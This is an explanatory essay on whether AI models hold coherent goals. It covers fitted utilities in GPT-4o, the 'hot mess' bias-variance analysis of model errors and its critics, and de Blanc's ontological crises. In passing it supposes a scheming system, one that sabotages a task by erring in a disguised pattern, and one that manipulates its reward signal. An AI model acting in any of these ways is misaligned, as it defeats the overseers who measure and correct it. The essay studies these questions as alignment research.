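Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When the amount was raised to $10,000, it chose the money in either order, and when the amount was lowered to $1,000, it chose the car. They conclude that "always A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Treating such answers as ties also made the utilities fit many models' choices better.

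This is a good explanation of the car example. But averaging the two orders removes an inconsistency before anyone measures the model's consistency, so the high scores describe the average, not each answer.

They also tried seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors, other labels for the options, and long stretches of computer code before the question. The utilities remained strongly correlated, but these checks were mainly on GPT-4o and its smaller version. A strong correlation is also easier to get when the options include both an asteroid striking the Earth and a gift of ten dollars, because those two will stay in the same order under almost any wording. The order of options with similar utilities could still change.

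A bigger change in wording does change the preferences. To compare models with politicians, the researchers told a language model that it was a particular politician and asked it the same kind of question. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. One network can therefore produce different sets of preferences. The fitted utilities may belong to the character a model plays by default, but they would still matter if it plays that character almost all the time.

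### Systematic and random errors

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent systems may be less coherent. He argued that people are cleverer than other animals, yet they undermine their own plans and change their objectives. In his survey, one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, while another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A commenter on the post replied that simple behaviour is just easier to describe as the pursuit of a goal. A ball rolling downhill, for instance, "minimises" its potential energy.

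Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea on AI models by splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They call the share of the total that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. For example, suppose the right answer is 10 and three systems answer the question many times:

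| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 7 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 7 or 10, equally often | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |

The first system makes the same mistake every time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal. The second is also wrong every time, but its mistakes vary and cancel out on average.

For most tests, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question and used versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

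Errors were more random on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were more random in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

On a general-knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of errors that were random fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

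The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Long reasoning doesn't always make errors more random. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance, in proportion to the number of attempts. Averaging is easy with exam questions but often impossible with real actions, because some, such as deleting a database, can't be undone and tried again.

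### What random errors say about goals

The blogger RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure, while a nearly perfect model could score close to 100% incoherent if its few remaining errors were random. He also reads the results on model size differently, noting that for Google's Gemma 3 models, the random share of error fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

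In the comments on the post, members of the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their claims about superintelligence went too far. One of them defended the main idea, arguing that a powerful system with random errors is less dangerous than one with systematic errors, because random bad behaviour would not add up over time or across copies. He also said that a scheming system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted.

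Whether a system's errors look purposeful depends on which outcome the researchers measure. A system that answers 7 or 13 equally often when the correct answer is 10 could be sabotaging the task by aiming to be wrong by 3 in either direction. Its purpose would be stable, but all its error would count as variance.

The finding about reasoning length is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one. The random errors would then be due as much to the questions as to the models. The tasks also had correct answers that matched what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers train a system towards the wrong target, bias could dominate as it gets more capable; Wiener's bottle factory would then fail in the same way every time.

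The results of *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible. *Utility Engineering* averaged many one-letter answers, which removes much of the random variation that *The Hot Mess of AI* aimed to measure. A model could have clear preferences on average and still act on them unreliably during a long task.

### When a better model of the world breaks a goal

A system that acts reliably could still lose its goal by learning more. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls a system's model of what the world contains its *ontology*. If the system's goal refers to things in its ontology, and it replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which he calls an *ontological crisis*. His example is a system that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms.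 After it learns quantum physics, its model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

People face such crises too. Doctors once treated a stopped heart as the sign of death. When ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, doctors could no longer apply the goal "keep the patient alive" without deciding what counted as alive.

De Blanc works through a much smaller case. A robot believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it discovers the corridor has five cells.

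He looks for a translation between the two models that lets each one simulate the other as accurately as possible. In his best result, the ends match the ends, the new second and fourth cells match the old second and third, and the new middle cell is about half of each. The robot can then value each new cell by the old cells it corresponds to:

| Old goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
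| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the second cell from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The translation preserves the first goal, which is de Blanc's, but may not preserve the second. In the old corridor, the second cell was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the new one, cell 2 is one step from the left end and cell 3 is two steps from the right end. The translation ranks cell 2 above cell 3, so the robot will stand in the wrong place if the designers cared about the distance from the right end.

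De Blanc presents his method as a first attempt that is too slow for large models. Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the system's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when its ontology changes. But the designers care about the world, not the signal, and the system might learn to manipulate the signal.

More capable systems will presumably revise their models of the world more often. If the new models use concepts people lack, people may be unable to tell what a system's original goal has become.

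### Three ways it could turn out

A more capable system could have a goal people can state, a coherent goal they can't state, or no stable goal. Each would leave different evidence:

| Outcome | Evidence for it | What people could predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goal people can state | A short statement, written in advance, predicts results in new situations | Whatever the goal mentions |
| A coherent goal they can't state | Repeated runs reach similar results, and fitted utilities predict new choices, but every short statement fails somewhere | Some common steps, such as acquiring energy |
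| No stable goal | Repeated runs reach different results, and utilities fitted in one setting fail in another | How often each kind of result occurs, if conditions stay the same |

In an ontological crisis, the results would change when the system learned something important. Repeated runs before that point would agree with one another, and so would repeated runs after it.

The second outcome is the hardest to confirm, because an observer who can't state a goal may just not have thought of the right words. The third is easy to confuse with it if researchers record the wrong feature of the results, as in the saboteur example. GPT-4o's valuations of human lives are some evidence for the second outcome, since a simple curve fits them although nobody intended them. But they come from forced choices about imaginary events. If they vanished when the model could answer "neither", they would be better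 evidence about the questionnaire than about the model's goals.

Researchers could distinguish between these outcomes by fitting utilities to a model's choices in short tasks, then repeatedly giving it a long task with several possible endings. If stronger models reached the ending with the highest utility more consistently, that would count heavily against the hot mess theory. If their choices in short tasks became more coherent but the endings still varied widely, people could learn what a system prefers and still be unable to predict the results of its actions.
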